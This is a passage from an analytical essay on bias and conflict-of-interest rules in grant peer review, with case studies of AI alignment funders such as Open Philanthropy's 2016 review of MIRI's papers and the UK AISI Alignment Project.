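Boudreau doubts that the difference is so large, because a reviewer who has already given a high score has little room to raise it. Among reviewers who started in the middle of the scale, the changes were nearly the same, 0.62 points down and 0.56 up. In Lane and colleagues' other comparisons within this group, part of the gap reappeared, for example 0.66 against 0.50 after adjusting for the exact starting score.

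If criticism has more effect than praise, an insider can help her camp more by attacking the rival proposal than by praising her camp's. In the two-proposal model, adding a point to one proposal has the same effect as taking a point off the other, but on a real panel the effects might differ.

Some reviewers also have more influence than others. In the first experiment, those in the top tenth by a measure of publications and citations changed their scores 24% less often than the rest, even though reviewers were anonymous to one another. Teplitskiy and colleagues note that if reviewers champion applicants they are connected to, this would favour applicants connected to the most prominent reviewers. They could not test this because the applicants were anonymous. Such an effect would undo part of the benefit of including insiders from opposing camps, since a junior member of one camp would not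 fully offset a famous member of the other.

When reviewers see one another's scores, their errors also become more alike, which reduces the benefit of averaging. Reviewers in these experiments who changed their scores almost always moved towards invented scores that contained no information. Lane and colleagues looked at the 160 cases in which the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' real scores. The spread of scores fell in both competitions, from 2.18 to 1.92 and from 1.14 to 0.95, and the revised scores would have replaced four in ten of the winners. Boudreau points out that this brings scores closer together without adding information.

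A funder might prefer to collect scores independently and average them. Boudreau describes an experiment by Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) in which two matched panels reviewed the same 65 proposals for the Academy of Finland. After discussion, the panels' scores differed by at least two points on a six-point scale for 26% of proposals. Averaging the reviewers' pre-discussion scores would have cut this to 14%. This suggests that discussion did not make decisions more consistent. These figures don't measure accuracy, however, since two panels of insiders from the same school of thought could agree perfectly and make the same mistakes.

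### What the model leaves out

A funder rarely knows how large b is. Comparing an insider's scores for the two camps won't reveal it, because her camp's proposals may really be better. A rough guess could still be useful. If her bias is 1.5 and the funder subtracts 1 point, her accuracy rises from 65% to 81%. If her bias is only 0.4, the same correction lowers her accuracy slightly, from 82% to 80%. But if she is harsh on her own camp, with a bias of −0.5, the correction makes the bias −1.5 and her accuracy drops from 81% to 65%. The funder needs to know the direction of the bias before correcting it, and the evidence on close reviewers goes in both directions.

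The model also assumes that the insider's bias is the same every time. A real reviewer might favour a close ally's proposal by 2 points and not favour another proposal from her camp at all. If her bias averages 0.5 but varies with a standard deviation of 1, her accuracy falls from 81% to 75%, because the variation acts like extra random error. This may help explain why department colleagues' scores predicted nothing in the Japanese data, although their average favouritism was modest.

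The size of the errors also depends partly on effort. If the outsider could reduce the error from 1.5 to 1.1 by spending more time on the proposals or asking a specialist factual questions, they would be as accurate as an insider with a bias of 1. It is less clear whether a funder can pay for that effort. Boudreau describes an experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics* in which a shorter deadline cut the median review time from 48 to 36 days, and a $100 reward cut it further to 27. These results are about speed, and faster reviews need not be more accurate.

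The model also assumes that both proposals are submitted, but people who expect to lose may stop applying. When an applicant from the other camp is missing, the proposal from the insider's camp wins automatically, which is the right result only half the time. If the insider has a bias of 1 and about a quarter of the other camp's applicants stop applying, her accuracy falls from 74% to the outsider's 68%, even though she scores proposals as before. This assumes that those who stop applying are as good as those who remain. With a bias of 0.5, about 42% would have to stop applying for her accuracy to fall to 68%.

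## Should intellectual closeness count as a conflict of interest?

In the two-proposal model, the best panel was a pair of insiders from opposing camps, but a funder can appoint them only if its conflict-of-interest rules allow it. Most public funders let people review work on their own subject but bar many close reviewers for other reasons, such as having recently written papers with the applicant.

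### What public funders exclude

Under guidance that NIH updated in November 2026, people may not sit on a panel if they have a major role in one of its applications or would gain money directly from it. Weaker ties put a reviewer "out of the room", meaning they can serve on the panel but can't read, discuss or score that application. This applies to reviewers who work at the applicant's institution, have an indirect financial interest of more than $10,000, have collaborated with a leading member of the project in the past three years, or were that person's trainee or adviser in the past ten years. NIH's *Revised Policy for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Initial Peer Review* (2012) set the limit for trainees and advisers at three years.

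NIH generally allows reviewers who work in the applicant's scientific area, belong to the same research network, or have been the applicant's co-author on a review article or a paper with a very large number of authors.

The US health department's regulation on peer review, HHS (2020), has a broader clause that requires reviewers to withdraw if they have "any other interest" in an application that is likely to bias them, or if they feel unable to be objective. An official could in principle apply this to a reviewer strongly attached to a theory. The regulation lets the NIH director waive a recusal if there is no other practical way to get expert advice and the conflict is too small to affect the reviewer's integrity. A funder in a small field could need that waiver often.

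The European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research, has a longer list of conflicts. Under its *Guide for Peer Reviewers to the Synergy Grant call 2026* (2025), reviewers must declare a conflict if they have collaborated with the applicant in the past five years or have ever been the applicant's mentor or student. They must also declare any past or present "scientific rivalry or hostility". Applicants may ask the council to keep up to four named people away from their proposal, and it may agree as long as it can still find qualified experts.

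The European Commission's *Expert Code of Conduct* (2024), which applies to the council's reviewers, makes one exception for scarce expertise. If few other people are qualified, someone employed by the applicant's institution may join the panel meeting, provided they work in a separate and largely independent department and the other panel members know about the tie. The code has no such exception for rivals.

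Two national funders address shared subjects more directly. In its *Declaration of interests*, UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, lets people in the same field assess each other's applications even if they know each other. But it counts a "professional advantage" from the outcome as a conflict, which on a broad reading could cover anyone whose subject gains from the grant. The DFG, Germany's main research funder, comes closest to treating the subject itself as a conflict. Its *Guidelines for Avoiding Conflicts of Interest* (2010) treat a reviewer with a project on a closely related topic as a possible competitor, and staff decide each case individually.

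| Funder | Collaboration with the applicant | Mentor or student | Same subject | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Bars for 3 years | Bars for 10 years | Generally no conflict | Not listed |
| European Research Council | Bars for 5 years | Bars permanently | Not listed | Bars |
| UKRI | Bars if close enough to affect impartiality | Bars for 3 years | No bar | Not listed |
| DFG (2010) | Bars if close and current or planned; otherwise case by case for 3 years | Bars until 6 years after it ends | Case by case if the projects compete | Only as a competing project |

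The European rule on rivalry could tilt a panel in the applicant's favor. A scientist who has spent ten years attacking the applicant's theory may have to step aside, while one who has spent ten years defending it can stay if they have never worked with the applicant. In the model, the rule removes one of the two opposing insiders and keeps the other. People can dispute a theory without being rivals, but reviewers have to decide for themselves when a disagreement has become a rivalry.

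### Is a viewpoint a conflict?

The fullest debate about whether viewpoints count as conflicts of interest comes from medicine. In 2005 a Scottish judge ruling on a smoker's case against Imperial Tobacco thought the company's well-paid expert witnesses were less biased than the unpaid experts on the other side, who had devoted their careers to the subject. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) uses the ruling to introduce its case against treating a commitment to a subject like a payment.

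Bero and Grundy propose three tests for a conflict of interest. The person must be able, at least in theory, to give up the interest, so shares in a company can qualify but a researcher's training can't. The interest must bias people in a consistent direction, as when company-funded studies favour the company's product. And its influence can extend far beyond one person, as when tobacco companies' sponsorship distorted research on second-hand smoke. Bero and Grundy also count friendships and family ties as conflicts, because people usually help their friends and harm their enemies, although the effects rarely go beyond the immediate decision. They don't count commitment to a school of thought, because nobody can give it up on request or predict which way it will bias a decision.

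They also warn about which experts are excluded when a funder treats opinions as conflicts. They cite an analysis of experts whom the US Food and Drug Administration had kept off its advisory committees because of "intellectual" conflicts. Each exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had excluded nobody for supporting a particular drug or device. This doesn't prove that the excluded experts would have changed the decisions, but it suggests that a rule against strong opinions can mainly exclude critics.

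Other writers think medicine has neglected these interests. *Understanding “interests”*, a historical study of conflicts in healthcare and biomedical science, accepts that non-financial conflicts have been studied less than financial ones. But it cites growing evidence, including work by Wiersma and colleagues, that non-financial conflicts cause problems for doctors and researchers. It sorts them into conflicts of viewpoint, career, personal relationships and status. It also reports that many authors in health journals consider such conflicts a problem, though their concern doesn't measure how much harm the conflicts do.

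Sorting the ties helps because Bero and Grundy's tests give different answers for different ones. Their test of whether a person can give up an interest is about which remedies are possible. A reviewer who can't stop believing in interpretability may still favour interpretability proposals, so the funder needs a way to deal with the bias whether or not it uses the word "conflict".

Their claim about the direction of bias fits the evidence on shared subjects, since close reviewers were kinder at NIH and harsher in the medical-school experiment. It may fit rival camps less well. When interpretability and control proposals compete for the same money, it is easier to guess which way a committed member of either camp will lean, although no study has measured this. One person's views may also have more influence in a small field, where the same few people may advise several funders.

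Bero and Grundy suggest choosing a panel whose members hold different opinions, instead of recusing people with strong ones. In their hypothetical grant panel, prospective members write a statement about their background and how it might influence their decisions. The funder checks whether any position has too many or too few supporters, adjusts the membership to correct this, and later publishes a summary of how the panel's make-up affected the results. Members with a relevant financial conflict still leave the discussion and the vote. The proposal is close to the panel of opposing insiders in the model, but nobody seems to have tested whether such statements reveal biases that reviewers haven't noticed in themselves.

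The dispute over breast cancer screening shows how hard it can be to tell a viewpoint from a financial interest. *Awareness of and reactions to mammography controversy among immigrant women* recounts that in 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of generalists, recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties. The American College of Radiology said that screening should begin at 40. Radiologists earn money from mammograms but also know a great deal about them, and the disagreement alone can't show which shaped their advice. The American Cancer Society, which doesn't depend on that income, agreed with the radiologists in 2009 and moved its starting age to 45 in 2015. In 2024 the task force lowered its starting age to 40, so anyone who had dismissed the specialists as biased in 2009 would have dismissed a position the generalists later reached.

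### Advising without voting

As a compromise, medical guideline panels have tried letting experts with a conflict contribute what they know but not make the decision. *The vexing problem of guidelines and conflict of interest* (Guyatt, Akl and colleagues, 2010) set out a plan for the American College of Chest Physicians' guidelines on preventing blood clots. According to Science Codex, the plan's first element was to treat intellectual conflicts as seriously as financial ones. Gordon Guyatt later told Healthy Debate (2012) that intellectual conflicts are "completely ubiquitous". If so, a panel can't simply exclude everyone who has one.

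More recent guidelines show how the compromise works. Under the *European Association of Endoscopic Surgery Clinical Practice Guideline Protocol*, on inflammation of the gallbladder, panel members with significant conflicts take part in every discussion of the evidence, but they leave before the panel words its recommendations and don't vote. For the *Saudi Critical Care Society clinical practice guidelines*, on preventing blood clots after injuries, the society allowed no direct financial conflicts, but members with an intellectual conflict lost only their vote on the topic concerned.

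The Saudi panel defined an intellectual conflict as leading clinical research directly relevant to a recommendation, which is much narrower than working on the same subject or sharing a school of thought. The concern, according to *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines*, is that a panellist who wrote one of the studies under review is likely to believe its results and want to promote them. The closest equivalent in grant review is a reviewer whose own method or result the proposal depends on. For an interpretability proposal, the Saudi rule would bar the inventor of the technique from voting without barring every interpretability researcher.

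The next edition of the chest physicians' guidelines shows the limits of such rules. *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit*, written by critics of the guidelines, reports that the college restricted the previous edition's first author because of financial and intellectual conflicts. He had declared payments from several companies, including makers of the drugs concerned. He remained first author of a separate Canadian guide, partly funded by Pfizer, which the critics say exaggerated the drugs' benefits. Because he had both kinds of conflict, the case can't show which one mattered, and the restriction didn't cover his work on the Canadian guide.

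The European Research Council already separates advice from decisions without treating its specialists as conflicted. Two to five outside specialists usually assess each proposal that reaches the second stage, and they may suggest questions for the applicants' interview. They don't attend the panel meetings, where members who act as generalists choose which proposals to recommend.

This arrangement reduces bias only if the people who vote can question the advice. If they defer to it, as a few reviewers in Lane and colleagues' experiments did, the specialist's bias will still determine the outcome.

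### The Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy

The Long-Term Future Fund, which backed much early alignment research, faced this problem with a small group of part-time members. In February 2020 one of them, Oliver Habryka, posted a draft *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy* on the Effective Altruism Forum for comment. The fund expected many of its grants to go to people its members already knew, so the drafters chose to rely mostly on disclosure rather than recusal.

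The draft added to a wider policy, itself unfinished, from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which covered jobs and money. The table combines the two:

| Member's tie to the applicant | What the member had to do |
|---|---|
| Works for the organisation, did so in the past 12 months, sits on its board or has a substantial financial interest in it | Recuse |
| Partner, or partner within the past year; close family | Disclose, with sufficient cause to recuse |
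| Substantial earlier relationship; partner's other partner; housemate; close friend or partner who depends on the applicant for work or money | Disclose publicly if the member votes and the fund makes the grant |
| Close friend (about four hours a month together); joint project involving at least $10,000 or more than 50 hours of work | Disclose |
| Ordinary friend | Nothing |

Neither policy restricted a member who simply shared the applicant's view of the problem. The draft's optional reasons for disclosure included the applicant belonging to a group the member had opposed, or competing with a project the member was involved in. Like the European rule on rivalry, the draft covered hostility but not theoretical agreement.

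Recused members gave up their vote, and the fund generally didn't intend to announce recusals. The wider policy also stopped members from proposing or arguing for a grant to their own organisation. They could still argue against one, or give colleagues relevant information neutrally, typically in answer to questions.

Several commenters found the draft too lax. One thought that a close friendship or an active collaboration should require recusal. Another thought this would do little harm, since the other members could still vote for the grant and the recused member could still tell them about the applicant.

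Habryka replied that recusal didn't work this way in practice. Usually only one or two members knew enough to judge a given application, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The fund could spend at most about an hour of joint time on each grant, which was too little for a recused member to pass on what they knew. In his experience, recused members usually stopped arguing for the grant, and it then became much less likely to be made. If a recused member did keep arguing for it, the others had to take their word for it and so voted mostly on how much they trusted that member.

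Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from this argument, noting that a Supreme Court justice who recuses himself takes no part in the debate or the vote. The commenter argued that the policy achieves nothing if a member with a large conflict effectively makes the decision anyway. The other members should research such applications themselves, the commenter said, partly to avoid an unfair preference for people "in the community". Habryka answered that the fund didn't have the time. When the only strong supporters of a grant had a weak conflict, the fund looked for more references and outside opinions but still counted those supporters' votes.

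### Friendship, money or viewpoint?

The two sides mostly agreed about financial conflicts of interest. When a commenter asked why the draft didn't require members to recuse themselves from grants to their own employers, Habryka pointed to the wider policy, which did require it.

Most of the argument was about friendship, but Habryka defended friends' votes mainly for their expertise. He thought that people with good reasons to believe in a project were also likely to know those who ran it. He may be right, but a reviewer can understand a subject without knowing the applicant. In the Japanese data, scores from reviewers in the applicant's field were the most informative, while scores from department colleagues predicted nothing. A fund with two members who understand a subject could therefore lose little by recusing the one who is friends with the applicant. Habryka's objection is much stronger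 when only one member understands the subject.

He also gave a reason to be strict about close relationships. More than half of the clearest abuses of power through conflicts of interest that he had seen, in the effective altruism community and elsewhere, came from romantic relationships that vague policies had failed to address. This is one person's experience, but it supports naming particular relationships in a policy, as the draft did, even though some commenters feared the details would put donors off.

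Another commenter quoted the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has said that it doesn't put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual "bubbles". It aims for a few very large successes and thinks it would miss some of them if it avoided close ties too strictly. This is a better argument for tolerating a shared viewpoint than for tolerating friendship. An unpopular idea may look promising only to people who already believe in the approach behind it, but being friends with its author is no reason to expect a large success. It also matters who needs to trust the decision. One commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy mainly advises a few donors who can ask for private details, while the fund's donors depended on what it published.

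Habryka also suggested giving a conflicted member's vote less weight. In the two-proposal model, an outsider and an insider with a 1-point bias were right 78% of the time when their scores counted equally. If the insider's score counts for a third of the average, accuracy falls to 75%, because this discounts her knowledge as well as her bias. Reducing her weight helps only if her bias is larger than about 2 points, twice the real difference between the proposals.

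Still, counting the insider's vote at one-third weight is more accurate than relying on the outsider alone, who is right 68% of the time, until the insider's bias reaches nearly 4 points. But it puts other applicants at a disadvantage. With a bias of 2, a better proposal from someone she doesn't favour wins 59% of the time, compared with 68% if she had stayed out. The calculation also assumes that the outsider reaches an independent opinion, which Habryka thought the fund rarely had time for.

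One commenter proposed that members report to a third party any tie that a reasonable person might consider relevant. The third party would then choose between recusal, publication, an extra opinion and no action. The commenter's test was whether customers in an ordinary pub would find the process legitimate. This arrangement could protect the fund's reputation without publishing private details, but Habryka worried about creating boards whose members had no time to think the cases through. The arrangement also works better for friendship and money than for viewpoint, because an outsider can easily see that two people live together but may not know that they share a disputed assumption about AI.

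A fund could also appoint members from outside its social circle, since they would have fewer friends among the applicants. They might still share the applicants' bias, because someone who has never met the applicants may have adopted the same theory from the same writings. Someone who rejects the theory, or has never heard of it, would bring a different viewpoint, but the fund would still need to find out whether they could judge the work.

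## Who judges alignment research, and what happened when outsiders did?

Most of the people known to judge alignment proposals come from the field or the community around it. The best-documented exception came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked outside computer scientists to review papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### The funders in late 2026

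Coefficient Giving relies mainly on its own staff to judge alignment research. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a MATS page for people who want to train with the team. Both programme officers listed there are former researchers. Jake Mendel worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Max Nadeau studied interpretability and the robustness of machine-learning models. The team interviews outside experts when considering new projects or drafting calls for proposals, but MATS mentions no outside panel that scores applications.

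Reviewers often have very little text to judge from. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* (2025) offered about $40 million for work in 21 research areas, and applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. That is too short to explain which rival methods have failed, so the reviewer has to know already.

Coefficient Giving puts more of its effort into creating projects than it used to. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a member of its staff describes how grantmakers identify a gap, find a founder to fill it and help set up the new organisation. The studies of close reviewers did not cover this situation. A grantmaker who thought of a project and chose its founder will presumably find the project harder to judge than a reviewer who only works on the same subject would.

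The same staff member also expects a single new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, about as much as 18 of the NIH grants Li studied. A panel of around 30 people scored each of those grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators. One of them, commenting on the Coefficient Giving post, said these evaluators have been in the community for a while and investigate for a month or two before moving millions of dollars, and asked why Coefficient Giving was so short of grantmakers if this worked. The Coefficient Giving staff member replied that designing new projects takes much more time and knowledge than responding to applications, and that private information counted against some of the other fund's grantees. On this account, a grantmaker's advantage comes partly from years of confidential reports, which no outside academic would have seen.

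The fund combines its evaluators' opinions through a procedure called the S-Process. Each evaluator ranks the projects, and each donor decides how much to rely on each evaluator. A donor could balance evaluators from opposing camps or listen to only one camp. Donors who want to support the same project split the cost.

The Long-Term Future Fund, whose draft conflict policy relied mostly on disclosure, has closed and was replaced by the Transformative AI Fund (EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*). The old fund started in 2017, when few others supported AI safety. It deliberately chose managers who spent most of their time on the kind of work they funded, such as research, policy or running organisations, and only a minority on grants.

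The managers left partly because they thought they had more useful things to do. Many of the grants they liked best, such as those to individuals or for work close to political advocacy, also created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund. They did not pass on the fund's name, because one of them thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and a new team should earn its own. That manager gave no figures on how the grants had turned out.

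Lowe Lundin leads the Transformative AI Fund, which accepts applications at any time and can make small grants to individuals and new organisations. One of the old fund's managers plans to advise the new fund. The old fund's former managers will still decide where up to three-quarters of its remaining money goes, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding round that Oliver Habryka started and that uses the S-Process. So, at least at first, many of the same people will be judging the same sort of proposal.

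The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which comes closest to ordinary academic review.

| Funder | Who judges | Their background | Part played by outside academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Staff grantmakers | Former safety researchers and generalists | Staff interview outside experts |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Temporary evaluators | Members of the AI safety community | None described |
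| Transformative AI Fund | Lundin, with a former Long-Term Future Fund manager as adviser | Grantmaking, in the adviser's case | None described |
| Alignment Project | AISI, expert reviewers, a moderation board and sometimes the co-funders | AISI does not name the reviewers | Most of the advisory board are professors |

### How Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI

MIRI, a nonprofit founded in 2000, had agent foundations as its main research programme in 2016. Open Philanthropy found its work especially hard to evaluate because it often did not belong to any academic subfield and few people clearly had the background to judge it.

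The foundation asked MIRI for its five most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. Three were finished papers, one was a draft, and the fifth was an unpublished result called logical induction. At the foundation's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, which would show what an additional employee might contribute. The foundation also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, since older work might have involved Paul Christiano, one of its advisers.

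Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of them read each of the four written papers. The foundation also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers, although the outside reviews it lists for each paper total only seven. No outsider reviewed logical induction, which MIRI wanted to keep confidential at the time. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk, heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

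The advisers knew alignment well but mostly belonged to a different camp from MIRI. When it announced the grant, MIRI (2016) mentioned that all four had recently co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about accidents in machine-learning systems, and that the foundation had said it wanted to fund work on those problems. Christiano was closer to MIRI than the others were, having written a paper with two of its researchers in 2015. The outside reviewers generally had no stake in alignment, but some worked on the same mathematics as MIRI. A reviewer could therefore be close to a paper's technique but not its purpose, or the reverse.

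### What the reviewers said

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the nine reviews of the three finished papers, five by outsiders and four by advisers.

The first paper is relevant to software that must decide whether to install a new version of itself. The software could require a proof that the new version is safe, but by Gödel's theorems a sufficiently rich logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the software can't fully verify a successor that reasons in the same way. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a tool for a proof-checking system that partly avoids this problem. It allows reasoning about proofs about proofs, to any fixed depth, but greater depth requires stronger assumptions about infinite sets.

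The one outside reviewer of this paper clearly knew the area. The reviewer called the results "an important milestone", estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and recommended supporting further work. The reviewer also noticed that the authors did not seem to have built the part that would check a new version's proofs. Self-updating software would need that part, and a non-expert might not have noticed it was missing.

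Both advisers who reviewed the paper said they were not well qualified to judge its technical quality, though one found it impressive. They mainly doubted that the paper mattered. They expected advanced AI to reason by heuristics or probabilities, not by proving theorems, so the obstacle probably wouldn't arise. One rated the paper about as promising as other AI safety research and said there was room for legitimate disagreement. The other rated it "less promising than usual".

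The second published set of reviews covers "Inductive Coherence", a paper on how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has had time to check. One outside reviewer gave the example of a digit of pi far beyond any yet calculated. Under ordinary probability theory, the chance of that digit being 7 is either 0 or 1, since the answer is already fixed, but a sensible guess is 1 in 10. The paper gives an algorithm whose probabilities become consistent with one another if it runs for long enough.

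Neither outsider was impressed. One, who disclosed that they were working on a related topic, complained that the algorithm was extremely slow and had no guarantee on the quality of its answers after a short time. The other wrote that the result's importance was largely subjective and that other people might feel differently. The adviser similarly worried that a system could satisfy the paper's condition and still be dangerously overconfident at any particular moment, but thought it very possible that they had misjudged the result.

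"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" is about making predictions when the correct answers arrive after longer and longer waits. The two outsiders agreed that it was not very significant but disagreed about its originality and difficulty. One listed earlier papers on delayed answers and said some already allowed unlimited delays, while the other knew of no other paper on the problem. One thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write them up correctly. The other thought any competent graduate student could derive them "in a day or two". The adviser saw little technical contribution but thought it worthwhile for someone to explore the general approach.

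The first of these outsiders also found gaps in the main proof. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications. He rejected the same reviewer's suggestion that a standard method might work just as well, because the paper contained an example designed to make that method fail. The reviewer had apparently missed this part of the paper's purpose.

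### The two groups answered different questions

The foundation set the outsiders and the advisers different tasks, so their reviews are not a straightforward comparison of outsiders with insiders. Before the reviews, the programme officer Nick Beckstead explained the plan to MIRI in an email that Soares later published. The outsiders were to assess the reasoning, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and how much the results improved the understanding of reasoning with limited computation. Beckstead specifically left AI risk out of their task. The advisers were to say how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and how much further work like this would help with AI risk.

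No outsider was asked whether the research would make AI safer, and the advisers could choose whether to comment on technical quality. The clearest disagreement, over the self-updating software, could therefore arise even if everyone held the same opinions, because a paper can be excellent as logic and still have little to do with future AI systems. In the medical-school experiment, by contrast, close and distant reviewers scored the same proposals on the same question.

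Beckstead also asked Soares to predict the reviews. Soares gave "Inductive Coherence" a 60% chance of a "meh" from the outsiders, and that is roughly what it got. He gave the paper on self-updating software a 10% chance of a good outside review, but it received the most favorable one. He said he would be quite surprised if reviewers called the result on delayed answers incorrect.

MIRI had warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence that it hadn't. For example, if reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time when MIRI had made no real progress and 70% of the time when it had, one unimpressed review would lower the estimated chance of progress from 50% to 47%. One favourable review would instead raise it from 50% to 60%.

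The warning was convenient for MIRI because any organisation could make the same excuse in advance. But the foundation saw no compelling alternative to the reviews other than the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other safety researchers.

### How far apart were the camps?

Soares thought two beliefs explained most of the difference between MIRI's research priorities and the advisers'. He was more pessimistic than they were about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he thought basic research could more easily change what sort of advanced AI people build first. Reviewers could not settle either question by reading a paper about digits of pi more carefully.

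He added that MIRI often chose problems by mathematical intuition, which was very hard to pass on to others. This makes a camp's judgement difficult for even a well-informed outsider to check, because the reasons may not appear in the proposal.

There is good evidence that the camps disagreed about relevance, since both sides wrote down their reasons and Soares replied point by point. The advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. This exchange is much weaker evidence about the whole field, because it comes from one organisation and four advisers who had written a paper together. The 21 research areas in the 2025 call show that the field is varied, but researchers can work on different problems and still respect each other's work. Only a survey of researchers'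 views on approaches other than their own could show how many belong to each camp and how firmly.

The advisers also disagreed about how valuable MIRI's direction could be. Some thought it could be valuable if someone pursued it well, and Christiano was the most optimistic. The foundation suggested that he might understand the problem better because he had thought about it longest. Another possible explanation, based on Van Wesep's argument, is that people who stay with a question tend to be those who overrate it. Christiano's work with MIRI might also have made him more favourable, as joint papers seem to have done for reviewers at *PLOS ONE*. We can't tell from one adviser's opinion which explanation is right.

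### The grants of 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, with less confidence, that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other work the foundation might support. It summed up the advisers' view of the reviewed work as what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

The foundation had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers, but it recommended $500,000. It recommended a grant at all partly because it doubted its own assessment, since so few people were clearly qualified to make one. It also wanted a variety of approaches in the field, valued MIRI's early role in drawing attention to the alignment problem, and thought MIRI deserved something for the time its staff had spent on the review. The reviews therefore seem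 to have reduced the grant but not determined whether MIRI received one.

A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It attributed the increase largely to a very positive review of logical induction, the result that outsiders had not seen in 2016. Logical induction is a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, and MIRI said it grew directly out of the two papers reviewers had found unimportant.

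The foundation did not name the reviewer, a machine-learning researcher. It said the reviewer was interested in AI safety and that the machine-learning community generally regarded them as outstanding, as did at least one of the foundation's close advisers. The foundation had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

The foundation said that it would not normally make such a large grant to any laboratory because of one review, and that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical. But this review made it more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. The foundation also worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement, because it had by then made several others in the area.

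A favourable review is less informative if the funder had to look hard for it. Suppose each qualified reviewer has a 10% chance of being enthusiastic about an unimportant result. If the foundation asks ten of them, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be enthusiastic. The foundation did not say how many people it had asked about logical induction, so readers can't tell how much this matters.

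The later review also does not show that the outsiders of 2016 were wrong. They had read different papers, which MIRI considered less significant than logical induction. Soares agreed that neither of the two earlier papers on logical uncertainty was "particularly compelling on its own". The outsiders could have been right about the papers they read but underestimated where the work was heading.

Dewey remained doubtful in 2017. He gave this kind of research about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it reached maturity. He counted its lack of strong supporters among AI researchers as evidence against it, but he also believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy that few professional philosophers had taken up. He reasoned that if philosophers could overlook good work because of MIRI's communication style or social position,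 computer scientists might do the same. Dewey thought this less likely, partly because the 2016 reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised one of them.

In February 2019 the foundation gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years. This time the investigator was the Committee for Effective Altruism Support (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019).

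None of this shows who was right about MIRI's research. Deep learning produced the most capable AI systems of 2026, so we now seem much closer to the situation in which the advisers expected MIRI's work to be least useful. But Soares never expected practical AI to be based on logic. He thought the designers of any advanced system would need a better theory of reasoning, which is still disputed. Later citations could show whether other researchers found the papers useful, but not whether the papers made any AI system safer.

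### A programme closer to academic review

The Alignment Project started in July 2025 and has £27 million in total funding from governments, philanthropists and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals in depth, and 60 won funding.

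UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that each shortlisted applicant works for four weeks with a "research sponsor", who helps improve the proposal. A panel independent of the sponsors then assesses it. Each co-funder may also score applications by its own criteria, so AI companies that co-fund the project can have a say in which alignment research they pay for.

However, the expert reviewers came in only after shortlisting, the stage at which about 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications (95%) failed. Applicants had 500 words at that stage to describe the problem and their approach, and the published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the results. AISI judged these applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability to deliver. It hasn't said who read them or how many of the later reviewers were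 academics. If the first readers favoured one camp, the expert panel could not have brought back the proposals those readers had rejected.

The advisory board, which guides the project's direction, is more academic than the other funders' known evaluators. UK AISI lists seven members, five of them professors of computer science, machine learning or psychology. A sixth, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, which is closely associated with the AI control camp. Two of the professors, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, say in their statements of support that provable guarantees are the right sort of approach to alignment, so academics from outside the field can evidently have methodological preferences too.

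Board members can also have ties to applicants. Yoshua Bengio is on the board, and one of the first 60 grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, for an AI system designed to be safe and show its reasoning. AISI does not say that board members score applications, and nothing in its account suggests Bengio took part in this decision.

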